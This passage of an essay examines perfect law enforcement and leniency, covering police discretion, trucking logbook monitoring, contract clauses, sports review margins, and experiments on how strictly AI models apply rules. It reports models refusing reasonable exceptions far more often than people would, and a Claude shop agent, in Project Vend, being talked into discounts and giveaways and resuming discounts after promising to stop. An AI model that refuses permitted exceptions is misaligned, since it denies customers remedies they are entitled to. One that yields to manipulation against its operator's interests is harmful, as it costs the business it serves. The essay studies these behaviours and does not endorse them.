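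Nobody knows in advance which laws later generations will regret. Re's narrator considers a machine that leaves room for experiment by reporting only one crime in three, chosen at random, and asks how anyone would explain this to the victims. Keeping automated detection out of homes, or limiting it to conduct that harms other people, would protect private experiments without leaving two-thirds of assaults unreported.

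The most serious worry is about who controls the enforcement system. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson considers surveillance systems that could detect virtually every crime committed outside the home. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Tokson on Artificial Intelligence and Near-Total Law Enforcement* (2026), his forthcoming article weighs near-total deterrence of such crime against loss of privacy and authoritarian abuse on an unprecedented scale. He also examines how politics might change when enforcement affects everybody rather than mainly disadvantaged groups, which could give powerful voters a reason to demand limits. He concludes by proposing ways to regulate these systems while keeping many of their benefits.

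A government that relies on thousands of police officers needs their cooperation, and some may refuse to arrest peaceful opponents. Replacing officers with cameras and software removes that check. Re's machine reports crimes by the police and by its own operators, though a government that could rewrite the law or the code could remove these safeguards. But dictatorships persecuted people using informers and paper files, so inefficient enforcement has never been a reliable protection.

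Full detection would be especially dangerous if officials could still choose whom to punish. Steven Foster, in Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, recalls the saying "show me the man, and I'll show you the crime". He says one attraction of perfect enforcement, which he goes on to reject, is that it would end this kind of selective prosecution. But selective prosecution would end only if everyone who broke the law were punished. An official who had a complete record of every citizen's violations and could ignore most of them would have more power to single out an enemy than any official has today.

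### Who gets the leniency

The kind of everyday tolerance that critics of perfect enforcement want to protect already produces unequal treatment. In Florida, the fine for speeding jumps at ten miles an hour over the limit, and highway patrol officers often write down nine for drivers who were going faster. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found that officers were less likely to give this discount to Black and Hispanic drivers than to white drivers. They estimated that about 42% of the officers discriminated.

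The same problem appears in decisions about whom to stop. Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues (2020) analysed nearly 100 million traffic stops in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Racial Disparities in Police Stops Across the United States*. Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race. The police also seemed to search Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than they required for white drivers.

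Prosecutors' choices can matter even more. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, compared people with similar criminal histories who were arrested for the same federal crimes. The odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence were 1.75 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Black defendants' sentences were also almost 10% longer, and these early charging decisions explained most of that gap.

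Unenforced laws also fail the people they are meant to protect. Re's narrator says that many of the Watcher's strongest supporters had lost relatives to murder or terrorism, or had survived sexual assault. He argues that crime before the Watcher produced "a million little tyrannies" that were as bad for the victims as an oppressive government. Road safety provides some evidence about the benefits of stricter enforcement. *Speed Cameras for the Prevention of Road Traffic Injuries and Deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 35 studies and found that crashes near speed cameras fell in every study that measured them. Fatal and serious crashes fell by 11% to 44%. Many of the studies had weak designs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

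Replacing officers with machines doesn't guarantee equal results. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in mostly Black and Hispanic parts of Chicago received camera tickets at about twice the rate of households in white areas. The cameras didn't detect race, but officials chose where to put them, and wide roads in some neighbourhoods encouraged speeding. Still, a city can publish each camera's location and move it, while the favours that thousands of officers do at the roadside are much harder to audit.

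On balance, the evidence is strongly against leaving leniency to individual officials when a legislature could write it into the law. The evidence is weaker against letting officials use their judgment in truly unusual cases, especially if they must give reasons that someone else can check.

### Five hundred tickets in an hour

Enforcing a law without officers also requires someone to turn it into code. A speed limit looks easy to code. The driver's intentions don't matter, as explained in a post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, so a program should only have to compare the car's speed with the limit.

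Shay, Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, who each independently wrote a program to issue mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets. Others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, which came to more than 500 for a single trip. Hartzog and colleagues note that at most two police cars usually watched the route, and often none did.

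The programmers disagreed about what counted as one offence. In a passage that Slashdot quotes, the researchers describe the choice between counting each reading as a separate violation and counting a continuous run of readings as one. An officer with a radar gun measures the speed once and stops the car, so this question doesn't arise.

Suppose a driver does about 70 mph in a 65 mph zone for ten minutes, briefly slowing below the limit twice. A sensor that takes a reading every second would record nearly 600 violations. A program that counted each continuous stretch of speeding as one violation would find three, and one that ignored small excesses would find none. At $50 a ticket, the driver would owe almost $30,000, $150 or nothing. A legislature that cut its fine from $500 to $50 could still produce absurd penalties if it didn't define the offence.

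One group of programmers received a specification that had gone through legal review. Their programs differed less from one another but still didn't all agree. The experiment covered only one trip, and the programmers had no legal training, so a real traffic authority would probably avoid the worst results by making choices that the legislature had never needed to make.

### Truck drivers and their logbooks

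The United States has already replaced loose enforcement with much stricter monitoring for long-distance truck drivers. Federal rules have limited their hours since the 1930s to stop them from driving while exhausted. In 2017, most could drive no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and then had to take 10 hours off.

Truck drivers used to record their own hours on paper, in blocks as long as 15 minutes, and the records were so easy to falsify that people called them "swindle sheets". A driver who had waited four hours at a warehouse could write the time down as rest. One who reached the legal driving limit half an hour from home could keep going and adjust the log afterwards. The sociologist Karen Levy explains in Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022) that trucking companies sometimes encouraged this because they wanted goods to arrive quickly.

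Drivers also had a financial reason to cheat. Ari Waldman notes in a Jotwell review of Levy's book *Data Driven* that companies pay truckers by the mile and not for the hours they spend loading, unloading or refuelling.

From 18 December 2017, nearly all of these trucks had to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and keeps a log that is much harder to falsify. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. The devices made violations easier to detect, but punishment was not automatic, because an inspector still had to stop the truck and check the log. In April 2018, inspectors began penalising drivers without a device more strictly.

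Violations of the hours rules fell quickly after the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate, according to early results that Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller describe in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. Before the mandate, inspectors found intentional violations in 10.6% of their checks on independent drivers with their own trucks. The rate fell to 8% in the first months and 6% under strict enforcement. The researchers suspect it stopped falling because inspections are so infrequent that some drivers still found cheating worthwhile.

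But unsafe driving increased. The next table compares roughly the first eight months of 2018 with the same period in 2017.

| Type of carrier | Change in weekly unsafe-driving violations | Change in weekly crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent drivers | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Carriers with two to six trucks | +18.6% | Similar increase |
| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

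Most large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the new requirement hardly affected them. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) therefore used them as a comparison group in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, subtracting the change among large carriers from the change among small ones (difference-in-differences). For carriers with a single truck, hours violations fell by 43% and unsafe-driving violations rose by 26%, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Crashes among small carriers didn't fall relative to those among large ones, and may have risen.

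When officials start watching one rule, people break a different one, which Scott and colleagues call "offense displacement." Suppose a driver who is paid 60 cents a mile used to drive 12 hours a day at an average of 60 mph, earning $432. An honest 11 hours at the same speed earns $396. To make $432 in 11 hours, the driver has to average more than 65 mph.

The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all carriers alike, such as a bad winter, but not of anything that affected mainly small carriers in 2018. If they took on more work than large carriers that year, for example, the extra work would have led to more crashes. Scott and colleagues accounted for shipment volumes, the number of carriers and the number of inspections, but shipment volumes are only a rough substitute for the miles each group drove. Their data also end less than nine months after the devices became compulsory,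 and don't show whether the drivers who stopped falsifying their hours were the same ones who started speeding.

A critic in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* accepts the findings on crashes but disputes those on speeding. He says speeding violations have decreased because many companies bought logging devices that also report a truck's speed to the office. Both accounts could be right, since independent drivers have no office monitoring their speed. The firmest safety finding is that crashes did not fall, but even that doesn't prove tired driving is harmless, because drivers may have been both better rested and in more of a hurry.

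The devices also gave employers more power. Levy describes the requirement in *Labor Under Many Eyes* as a foundation for much wider surveillance by companies, which could now use the same equipment to track fuel use, routes and braking. Waldman recounts an exchange from Levy's book in which managers repeatedly messaged a sleeping driver to ask why he wasn't moving when he still had legal driving hours left. When he said there was a bad storm, they replied that the Weather Channel showed only a small shower. The managers were treating the legal maximum as something like a target. With a paper log, the driver could more easily have kept those remaining hours to himself.

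Better detection soon led to pressure to change the rules. In FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020), the federal agency responsible for truck safety explains that the devices' effect on compliance prompted numerous requests for flexibility, including some from members of Congress. It loosened four rules from September 2020:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for short trips | 12-hour day, within 100 air miles of base | 14-hour day, within 150 air miles |
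| Bad weather or traffic | Two extra hours of driving, but no longer working day | Working day also up to two hours longer |
| 30-minute break | Off duty, within 8 hours of starting work | After 8 hours of driving; other work counts as the break |
| Splitting the 10 hours of rest | At least 8 hours in the truck's bed; the shorter rest used up part of the 14-hour day | At least 7 hours in bed; neither rest uses up the 14-hour day |

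The change to the break requirement shows how strict monitoring can expose a badly designed rule. Under the old rule, a driver who had spent an hour unloading still had to take a half-hour off duty before driving on. With a paper log, he could have recorded part of the unloading as a break. Under the new rule, unloading counts as the break, which FMCSA estimated would save trucking companies about $2.8 billion over ten years. The agency kept the 11-hour limit on driving and rejected a proposal to let drivers pause the 14-hour clock for up to three hours.

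This episode fits Volokh's prediction better than Re's. But truckers are organised and fairly sympathetic, and their industry has influence in Congress, while people convicted of drug offences have none of those advantages. Even for truckers, the correction took nearly three years, and FMCSA's assurance that it wouldn't reduce safety was a forecast, like the earlier figure of 1,844 prevented crashes. The new rules also didn't change drivers' pay, so a driver delayed at a warehouse still had a reason to make up the time on the road.

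## How strictly AI models apply rules in experiments

Electronic logs recorded truck drivers' violations, but a human inspector still decided what to do about them. An AI agent in the inspector's place could also make exceptions, but in experiments, models from 2024 and 2025 rarely did, even where most people would have. They often seemed able to recognize unusual cases, so they may have applied the rule strictly in part because nobody had told them they could depart from it. Newer models come close to human judges in criminal sentencing, where the law expects the judge to weigh the circumstances.

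### A torn shirt and a bag of flour

Suppose a shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that arrived torn. An AI agent might refuse because it doesn't recognize that the request is unusual. It might recognize that the customer isn't to blame but treat exceptions as a manager's decision. Or it might make exceptions, but in different cases from the ones people would choose. A more capable model would be less likely to overlook what is unusual about the request. An agent that treats exceptions as outside its authority needs different instructions, and one that makes odd exceptions probably needs examples of good ones.

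*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) tested the shirt case and nine others. Each case had a policy and six versions of a request that violated it, most ranging from slight violations to serious ones. The researchers put the cases to 303 Americans and 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The models nearly always refused the torn shirt, but 72.7% of people would have accepted it. In another case, a friend baking a birthday cake has asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the cheapest bag costs $10.01. 92.3% of people would have bought it. People became stricter as the violation grew. Most would have delivered a pizza to a house 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 90.6% refused at 15 miles. The models mostly refused at both distances. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often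 than people in all 60 versions of the cases. Google's models, the most flexible, did so in 48.

The shirt and flour cases test different abilities. OpenAI's o1 refused the return on the ground that the shirt was not in its original condition. That reading is doubtful, because the shirt arrived torn and was still in the condition the shop supplied it in, and the law usually gives buyers a remedy for damaged goods. An agent that enforced the terms perfectly might well have to accept the return.

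In the flour case, by contrast, the wording is clear, so the agent has to work out what the friend would want. When told to judge by consequences, GPT-4o reasoned that spending the extra cent might upset the friend and damage trust. The question required a yes or no answer, which made the choice harder than in real life, where the agent could message the friend.

Changing the prompt helped little. Telling models to reason from an ethical theory mostly gave them new justifications for refusing. Making GPT-4o mini reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. None of these prompts gave models permission to make exceptions, so the experiment can't show how much of the strictness came from uncertainty about whether they had that authority.

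Further training on people's answers, known as fine-tuning, worked much better. The table shows the average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on unfamiliar cases | 23.6 | 15.8 |

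Explanations helped GPT-4o more than bare answers did, even though it saw only 50 explanations per case, compared with 303 bare answers. Bare answers worked slightly better for Gemini. OpenAI's system rejected some of the training data, so the GPT-4o figures cover different sets of cases and the comparison is rough. Still, both models applied what they had learned to new situations. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also checked that the models had not simply become more lenient overall. The models' refusals now depended on the severity of the violation, as people's did.

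A company could presumably train an agent on its own staff's decisions in the same way. It might prefer their decisions to those of members of the public, who don't pay for the refunds.

### Law, justice and hardship

Models have behaved similarly when asked to act as judges. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced law against justice, while the models largely ignored whether the result was just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

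The models could apparently identify the just outcome, since they chose it on request, but they didn't give it any weight when the instruction mentioned only the law. Asking them for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider how sympathetic a party was, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people.

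Katz has also studied how people respond when the other party to a contract faces genuine hardship. According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes waived their rights and even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and treated strict enforcement as legally correct and the right thing to do. This threatens tolerated breach more directly than a model's refusal to bend a shop's policy, because a party can waive a right without stretching the terms.

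Rizner and Krzus found that models of this period varied in their advice on whether to break a contract, from almost never to always. Newer agents have often broken contracts of their own. A model that strictly applies someone else's rule can therefore be much less strict about keeping its own side's promises.

### Two experiments with federal judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like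 a judge, but none worked.

In a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, the two researchers compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a more technical question, whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Some judges had to use Wyoming's test, a rule that points to the place of the accident, and others South Dakota's, a standard that favors the state with the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time with both tests. The judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's April 2026 lecture.

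The study counted a decision as correct only if it followed the law, though Posner and Saran acknowledged that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 can apply a legal test accurately, but weaker evidence about hard cases, because few people would think it unjust to apply Nebraska's law instead of Kansas's.

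Posner suggests that models are formalists because they learn from the "official story" of law. Judges write opinions that present the result as required by law, whatever else influenced them, so a model trained on millions of opinions learns much more about how judges justify decisions than about how they reach them. This would explain why asking a model to predict a judge's decision made it only a little more flexible.

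### Whether following the law every time is a fault

The war crimes experiment makes it easy to argue for strict judges. A defendant's appeal shouldn't depend on whether the case file makes him likeable. Leniency based on sympathy may also follow race or class, as the Florida highway patrol's discounts for speeding drivers did. A judge who ignores sympathy treats similar cases the same way, and lawyers can predict that judge's decisions.

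Posner and Saran nevertheless concluded that GPT-4o was the worse judge. In passages that Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge, quotes, they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students did, and that students are presumably worse judges than professionals.

The comparison with students is suggestive, but people can learn bad habits from experience as well as good judgment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was, but didn't test whether judges could identify cases where the law itself gave a bad result.

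Whether discretion is worth having depends largely on how well a judge can tell which cases need an exception. Suppose that following the rule produces a bad outcome in 50 of 1,000 cases. A strict judge gets those 50 wrong. A flexible judge makes an exception in 40 of them, but also makes needless exceptions in 2% of the other 950 cases. That adds 19 mistakes to the 10 bad cases the judge missed, for a total of 29. If the judge made needless exceptions in 6% of the ordinary cases, the total would be 67, more than the strict judge's 50. The two judges do equally well when the rate of needless exceptions is about 4.2%. If bad outcomes were rarer, the flexible judge would need a lower rate to match the strict one.

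### Guide dogs and parrots

Other experiments show that models can look beyond a rule's wording. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked people and models whether somebody had broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog violates the rule's text but not its purpose, while a woman who brings a squawking parrot does the reverse.

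Both a rule's text and its purpose affected the answers of people and of every model. The researchers wrote some of the stories after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. People unexpectedly gave the text slightly less weight in these new stories, and so did the models. In a later test of four smaller models, the median correlation between their ratings and people's was about 0.91. Making newer models such as GPT-5.5 reason for longer changed little, although Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text somewhat less weight when it reasoned more.

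A high correlation means that the models and people rank the cases in a similar order, but they can still disagree about which cases break the rule. In cases where only the text was violated, for instance, Claude 3 Opus answered that the person had broken the rule 89% to 98% of the time, depending on whether it was prompted to answer quickly or to reflect.

Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* offers some contrary evidence. It describes more than 800,000 queries in which a researcher named Chen tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could stand in for an ordinary reader of legal texts. One Harvard professor took the results to show that the models don't yet interpret texts as people do.

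GPT-4o offers the most useful comparison because it was tested in both the restaurant and flour experiments. It considered a rule's purpose when judging whether somebody had broken it, yet wouldn't spend an extra cent on a friend's flour. Its strictness is therefore unlikely to come entirely from a failure to understand purposes. But deciding that a guide dog doesn't break the restaurant's rule only requires interpreting the rule, while paying $10.01 for the flour requires overriding an instruction. A model might do the first but treat the second as outside its authority.

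### What counts as reasonable

A model can apply a standard such as "reasonable notice" flexibly without departing from the text. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 to put a number on 25 such standards, and compared the answers with a survey of 500 people. They cite Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) as early evidence that models share some of the concepts people use in these judgments.

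The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's. There was no statistically significant difference between models and people on how many weeks late a building project could reasonably finish, the question closest to the glassworks' late delivery. But the models tended to accept smaller unexpected costs on a $10,000 building contract than people did.

The models also agreed with one another much more than people did. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly all of them answered 24. Patel and colleagues observe that the models treated a standard as a rule. The number may have come from statutes in several American states, which set the notice period at 24 hours. The questions also included no facts, such as a burst pipe or a tenant who works nights, so the models had nothing to adjust their answers to. The experiment shows what models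 assume by default, but not how well they would respond to such details.

### Sentencing in 128 criminal cases

*JusticeAxis*, a benchmark that Tu, Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, gave models those details. It contains real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and documents. Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case: the court's actual decision, one that applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one that rested on arguments with no proper legal basis. Each model chose the charge and the sentence, and the researchers measured which of the three outcomes it came closest to.

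| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid application | Closest to ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.75% | 5.47% | 0.78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.62% | 5.47% | 3.91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.84% | 7.81% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.38% | 11.72% | 3.91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.41% | 11.72% | 21.88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.69% | 14.84% | 30.47% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.38% | 20.31% | 45.31% |

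The first four are commercial models, and their errors usually came from applying rules too rigidly. The other three have openly available weights, and they more often erred by relying on grounds that the case didn't support. GPT-5.6 made errors in only eight of the 128 test cases, and seven of those were too rigid. The best models still seem to lean towards strictness, but this affected few decisions.

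Coming closest to the court's decision is easier than matching it. GPT-5.6 chose exactly the right sentence in 85.16% of cases. The court may also have been wrong. The cases were public, so a model might have recognised some of them, although the researchers changed the names.

Even with these reservations, the results are far from the near-universal refusals in the shirt experiment. Progress probably explains some of the difference, since more than a year separates many of the models. But the task also changed. Sentencing law usually gives the judge a range and expects the circumstances to affect the choice within it, so a lenient sentence can apply the law without making an exception to it. The models were also shown how other courts had decided comparable cases.

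Tu and colleagues gave Qwen a system that established the facts step by step and supplied lessons from earlier cases. The share of Qwen's judgments closest to the court's rose from 54.7% to 85.2%. When they removed the lessons about how circumstances had affected past outcomes, Qwen's mistakes shifted back towards applying rules too rigidly.

An experiment could separate the effect of model improvements from the effect of permission by giving late-2026 models the shirt and flour cases with and without a sentence allowing reasonable exceptions. If that sentence closed most of the gap, a company's instructions would matter more than its choice of model.

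### Developers and deployers choose how strict to be

Developers already choose how strictly their models apply rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Most of it explains why Claude should act in certain ways and leaves Claude to judge how to apply that reasoning. It also includes a few firm rules, such as never helping anyone build biological weapons, for especially high-stakes matters.

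Anthropic's reasons overlap with the older debate about rules and standards. It considers rules more predictable and harder to argue around, but accepts that they fail in situations nobody foresaw. It is also concerned that training a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does the person no good, might teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Training a shop's agent to refuse every torn shirt could conceivably have a similar effect.

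A company that deploys Claude can narrow what Claude does. Under its constitution, Claude should follow even unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. A shop could therefore make the same model strict, by telling it to refer every exception to a manager, or more lenient, by letting it approve refunds of up to $50 for goods that arrived damaged.

The shop's own interests will affect that choice. It might authorise generous exceptions for regular customers and none for people unlikely to return, just as a car rental company has little reason to forgive a scuff.

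A developer's stated aims also can't replace measuring how strictly its model applies rules. Anthropic says it generally prefers judgment to rigid rules, yet Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest share of rigid misses among the four commercial models in JusticeAxis. The differences are small enough that they may be due to chance.

### Customers who argue

An agent that can make exceptions gives people a reason to argue for them. In Project Vend, a 2025 trial, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Employees talked the model into handing out discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were employees. The model announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

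Human shop assistants also give in to persuasion, but they tire of a customer who keeps coming back. Suppose an AI agent starts each conversation afresh and wrongly grants an exception in one out of 50. Someone who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. That person can also post the successful message online for others to use on any copy of the agent.

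The shop can limit repeated requests, ask for a photograph of the tear or cap the total value of exceptions. These measures protect the shop without making the agent rigid, though they mean more work for honest customers. A model that ignores sympathy, as GPT-4o did in the war crimes case, is less vulnerable to one common kind of persuasion. Some of the strictness in these experiments may therefore be useful to companies whose agents deal with strangers.

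### One judgment in every shop

Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops, and each manager has a 5% chance of misjudging a new kind of request. If the managers decide independently, about 50 shops will get it wrong. If one model with the same 5% chance of error makes the same decision for every shop, either all 1,000 get it right or all 1,000 get it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a customer who gets a wrong answer from the model can't get a better one at another shop.

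Uniformity has advantages. A model treats all customers the same, at least if it isn't biased, and the chain can correct a mistake everywhere at once. But the chain has to notice the mistake first, and disagreement among managers can show that a question is hard. Katz and Zamir, who found much less variation among models than among humans, consider this consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its shortcomings. Posner wants a human to keep deciding the closest cases, even if the decision amounts to a coin flip, so that people can argue about it.

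A tilt shared by many models is harder to notice than a single bad decision. In the reasonableness survey, the median model would let an employer bar a former employee from working for competitors for 12 months, while the median person would allow six. The median model would let the government detain an immigrant for 90 days before deportation, while the median person would allow 10. Patel and colleagues don't think the models diverged wildly from people on any question, but a ninefold difference in detention time seems large. They didn't design the questions to detect bias, and they regard the evidence of an apparent tilt towards governments and companies as preliminary.

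If employers, employees and arbitrators all consulted models with the same bias, their idea of a reasonable restriction might gradually move towards 12 months without anyone arguing for it. Checking with another developer's model might not reveal the bias, since the 26 models came from six developers and many such models learn from overlapping collections of web pages.

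## Whether tolerance can be written into the terms

People who find some leniency useful can write it into the contract and have an AI agent enforce it as strictly as the other terms. This works well for common problems that drafters can describe in advance. It works less well when people exploit a published exception, when the leniency was meant as a favour, or when nobody foresaw the problem. People who have no say in the terms can't add leniency this way.

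### Clauses that forgive

Drafters already have several ways of writing leniency down. The table shows how the jam maker and the glassworks might use them.

| Clause | What it might say | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Jars due on Monday may arrive by Wednesday without charge | Nothing, if the dock logs arrivals |
| Cure period | The glassworks has five days to replace faulty jars | Whether the new jars are sound |
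| Materiality threshold | The jam maker may reject the order only if more than 100 jars are unusable | What "unusable" means |
| Force majeure clause | A flood or a war excuses late delivery | Whether the flood caused the delay |
| Hardship clause | If the price of gas doubles, the firms must renegotiate | What a fair new price would be |
| Cap on claims | Late charges may not exceed $800 per order | Nothing |
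| Power to excuse | The purchasing manager may cancel any charge | When to cancel one |

A force majeure clause covers events outside a party's control that prevent it from performing, while a hardship clause covers performance that is still possible but has become far more expensive. Construction contracts often let a named engineer extend deadlines.

If jars are due on Monday and the contract allows two days of grace, then charges $250 for each later day, the glassworks pays nothing for jars that arrive on Wednesday and $500 for jars that arrive on Friday. Software can enforce these terms exactly because the leniency is written into them. Strictly speaking, the contract has less slack because it demands less to begin with, but the glassworks gets the same two days.

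### When the margin becomes the limit

If the police announce that they will enforce a 50 km/h limit only from 55, many drivers will treat 55 as the limit. New Zealand's police tried to prevent this. In 2004 their commissioner insisted that the 10 km/h margin was a "tolerance" and not a de facto maximum (New Zealand Police, 2004). Ten years later, another commissioner said drivers often set their cruise control to what they believed the tolerance was, such as 110 km/h. He decided to drop the tolerance for the summer, according to a press report quoted by the transport blog Greater Auckland (2014). Officers kept their discretion, and speed cameras kept a margin of 4 km/h.

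Drivers respond to the margin. *The impacts of a reduced speed enforcement tolerance threshold on road safety* (2014) examined an earlier two-month campaign in which the police cut the margin from 10 km/h to 4 km/h. Speeding by up to 10 km/h fell by 36%, and speeding by more than that fell by 45%. The old margin hadn't covered the faster drivers, so publicity or fear of stricter policing probably explains part of the change. Crashes also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

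A margin is still useful for measurement errors. If the limit is 50 and a camera is as likely to read slightly high as slightly low, a driver doing exactly 50 would get a ticket about half the time without a margin. A margin of 5 protects that driver, but a driver who aims for 55 runs the same risk the margin was supposed to remove. The authorities could post a limit of 45 to get traffic moving at 50, but this would slow down people who obey the signs.

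Contracts can avoid some of this by limiting the total tolerance. Instead of two free days on every order, the glassworks could have six free days a year. If it used them all in January to save on shipping, it would have none left when a furnace broke in June. A charge that starts low and rises with each day of delay would also discourage the glassworks from treating Wednesday as the real deadline, while keeping the cost of an accidental delay small.

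### How baseball and football redrew their lines

Baseball and football had to choose their margins explicitly once cameras could measure what officials used to estimate.

Baseball's flat strike zone is 17 inches wide, the same as home plate, and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. MLB (2026) reports that umpires had been calling a rounder zone that reached from 24.2% to 55.6%. For a six-foot batter, the machine's zone extends from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, while the umpires' zone extended from 17.4 to 40.0 inches at its extremes. The league's compromise therefore still cut about 3.5 inches from the height pitchers had been getting.

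The league kept some slack by limiting who could demand an exact measurement and how often. It first tried the challenge system in the minor leagues in 2022, and gave up on full automation by the end of 2024. Full automation had led to more walks and a slower game, and it removed the value of "framing", a catcher's skill at receiving a pitch so that it looks like a strike. The league approved challenges in September 2025, and the chairman of its rules committee said they corrected important mistakes while "retaining the human element of the game" (Michigan Public, 2025).

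In 2026, the new system's first season, players made 10,557 challenges and won 5,686 (54%), according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). That came to 4.35 challenges a game. Catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. With only two failures allowed, players have to decide which calls are worth disputing. Some teams don't let their pitchers challenge at all.

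A supply contract could copy the challenge system. The jam maker might get ten automatic penalty claims a year and lose one whenever a claim failed. It would probably save them for serious breaches and let a two-day delay pass. But the challenge system mainly tolerates officials' mistakes, which is different from forgiving a player who broke a rule. A buyer might also let a breach pass only because it was saving its limited claims for another supplier.

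Football's problem was with the offside rule. Roughly, an attacker is offside if any part of the body that can score is ahead of the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball. Once video referees could measure this, they disallowed goals because an attacker's toe was ahead. The Business Standard's *'Huge change' coming as IFAB conduct offside rule review* reports that the president of European football's governing body objected that a player one centimetre ahead was not really offside, "because that is not the meaning of the rule".

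England's Premier League responded in the 2021–22 season by drawing thicker lines and treating an attacker as onside if the lines overlapped. It kept this margin when it switched on 12 April 2025 to cameras that place the lines automatically, according to the Premier League's *Semi-automated offside technology* (2025). The margin is about 5 cm, whereas other competitions judge offside to the millimetre, as the BBC's *Why VAR offside images are not always what they seem* explains. Planet Football describes a goal by Liverpool's Florian Wirtz at Fulham that stood because he was within the margin, although the linesman had flagged him offside.

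Five centimetres is a plausible allowance for error. Some of the league's cameras take 100 pictures a second. If an attacker runs 5 metres a second faster than the defender, the gap between them changes by 5 cm from one picture to the next, so the moment of the pass matters unless the software can work out what happened between pictures.

But an attacker who is 5.1 cm ahead now has the same complaint that an attacker 1 mm ahead had before. David Elleray, technical director of the body that writes football's laws, made this point about proposals to require a clear gap between the players. He said such a rule would still need a "forensic judgement" and that the game had to ask whether it was "being accurate about the right thing". Arsène Wenger, the former Arsenal manager, proposed treating attackers as onside if any part of them was level with the defender. The lawmakers didn't adopt his proposal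 but continued testing, according to Telegrafi's *IFAB decides on Wenger's proposal for new offside rule*.

A published margin is safest where people can't control their conduct precisely enough to use it up. A sprinting attacker in football can hardly aim to be 4 cm offside, but a driver can use cruise control to hold a speed of 55. Delivery dates are more like speed limits in this respect.

### Leniency that nobody can count on

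Some authorities keep their leniency secret to try to stop people from exploiting it. The Week's *Speed camera tolerances* reports that nine British police forces refused to reveal their speed camera thresholds because drivers might speed up. London's Metropolitan Police does publish its threshold, which is 10% over the limit plus 2 mph, so enforcement in a 30 mph zone normally starts at 35 mph. The force says it may change the threshold at any time and officers can still use discretion below it.

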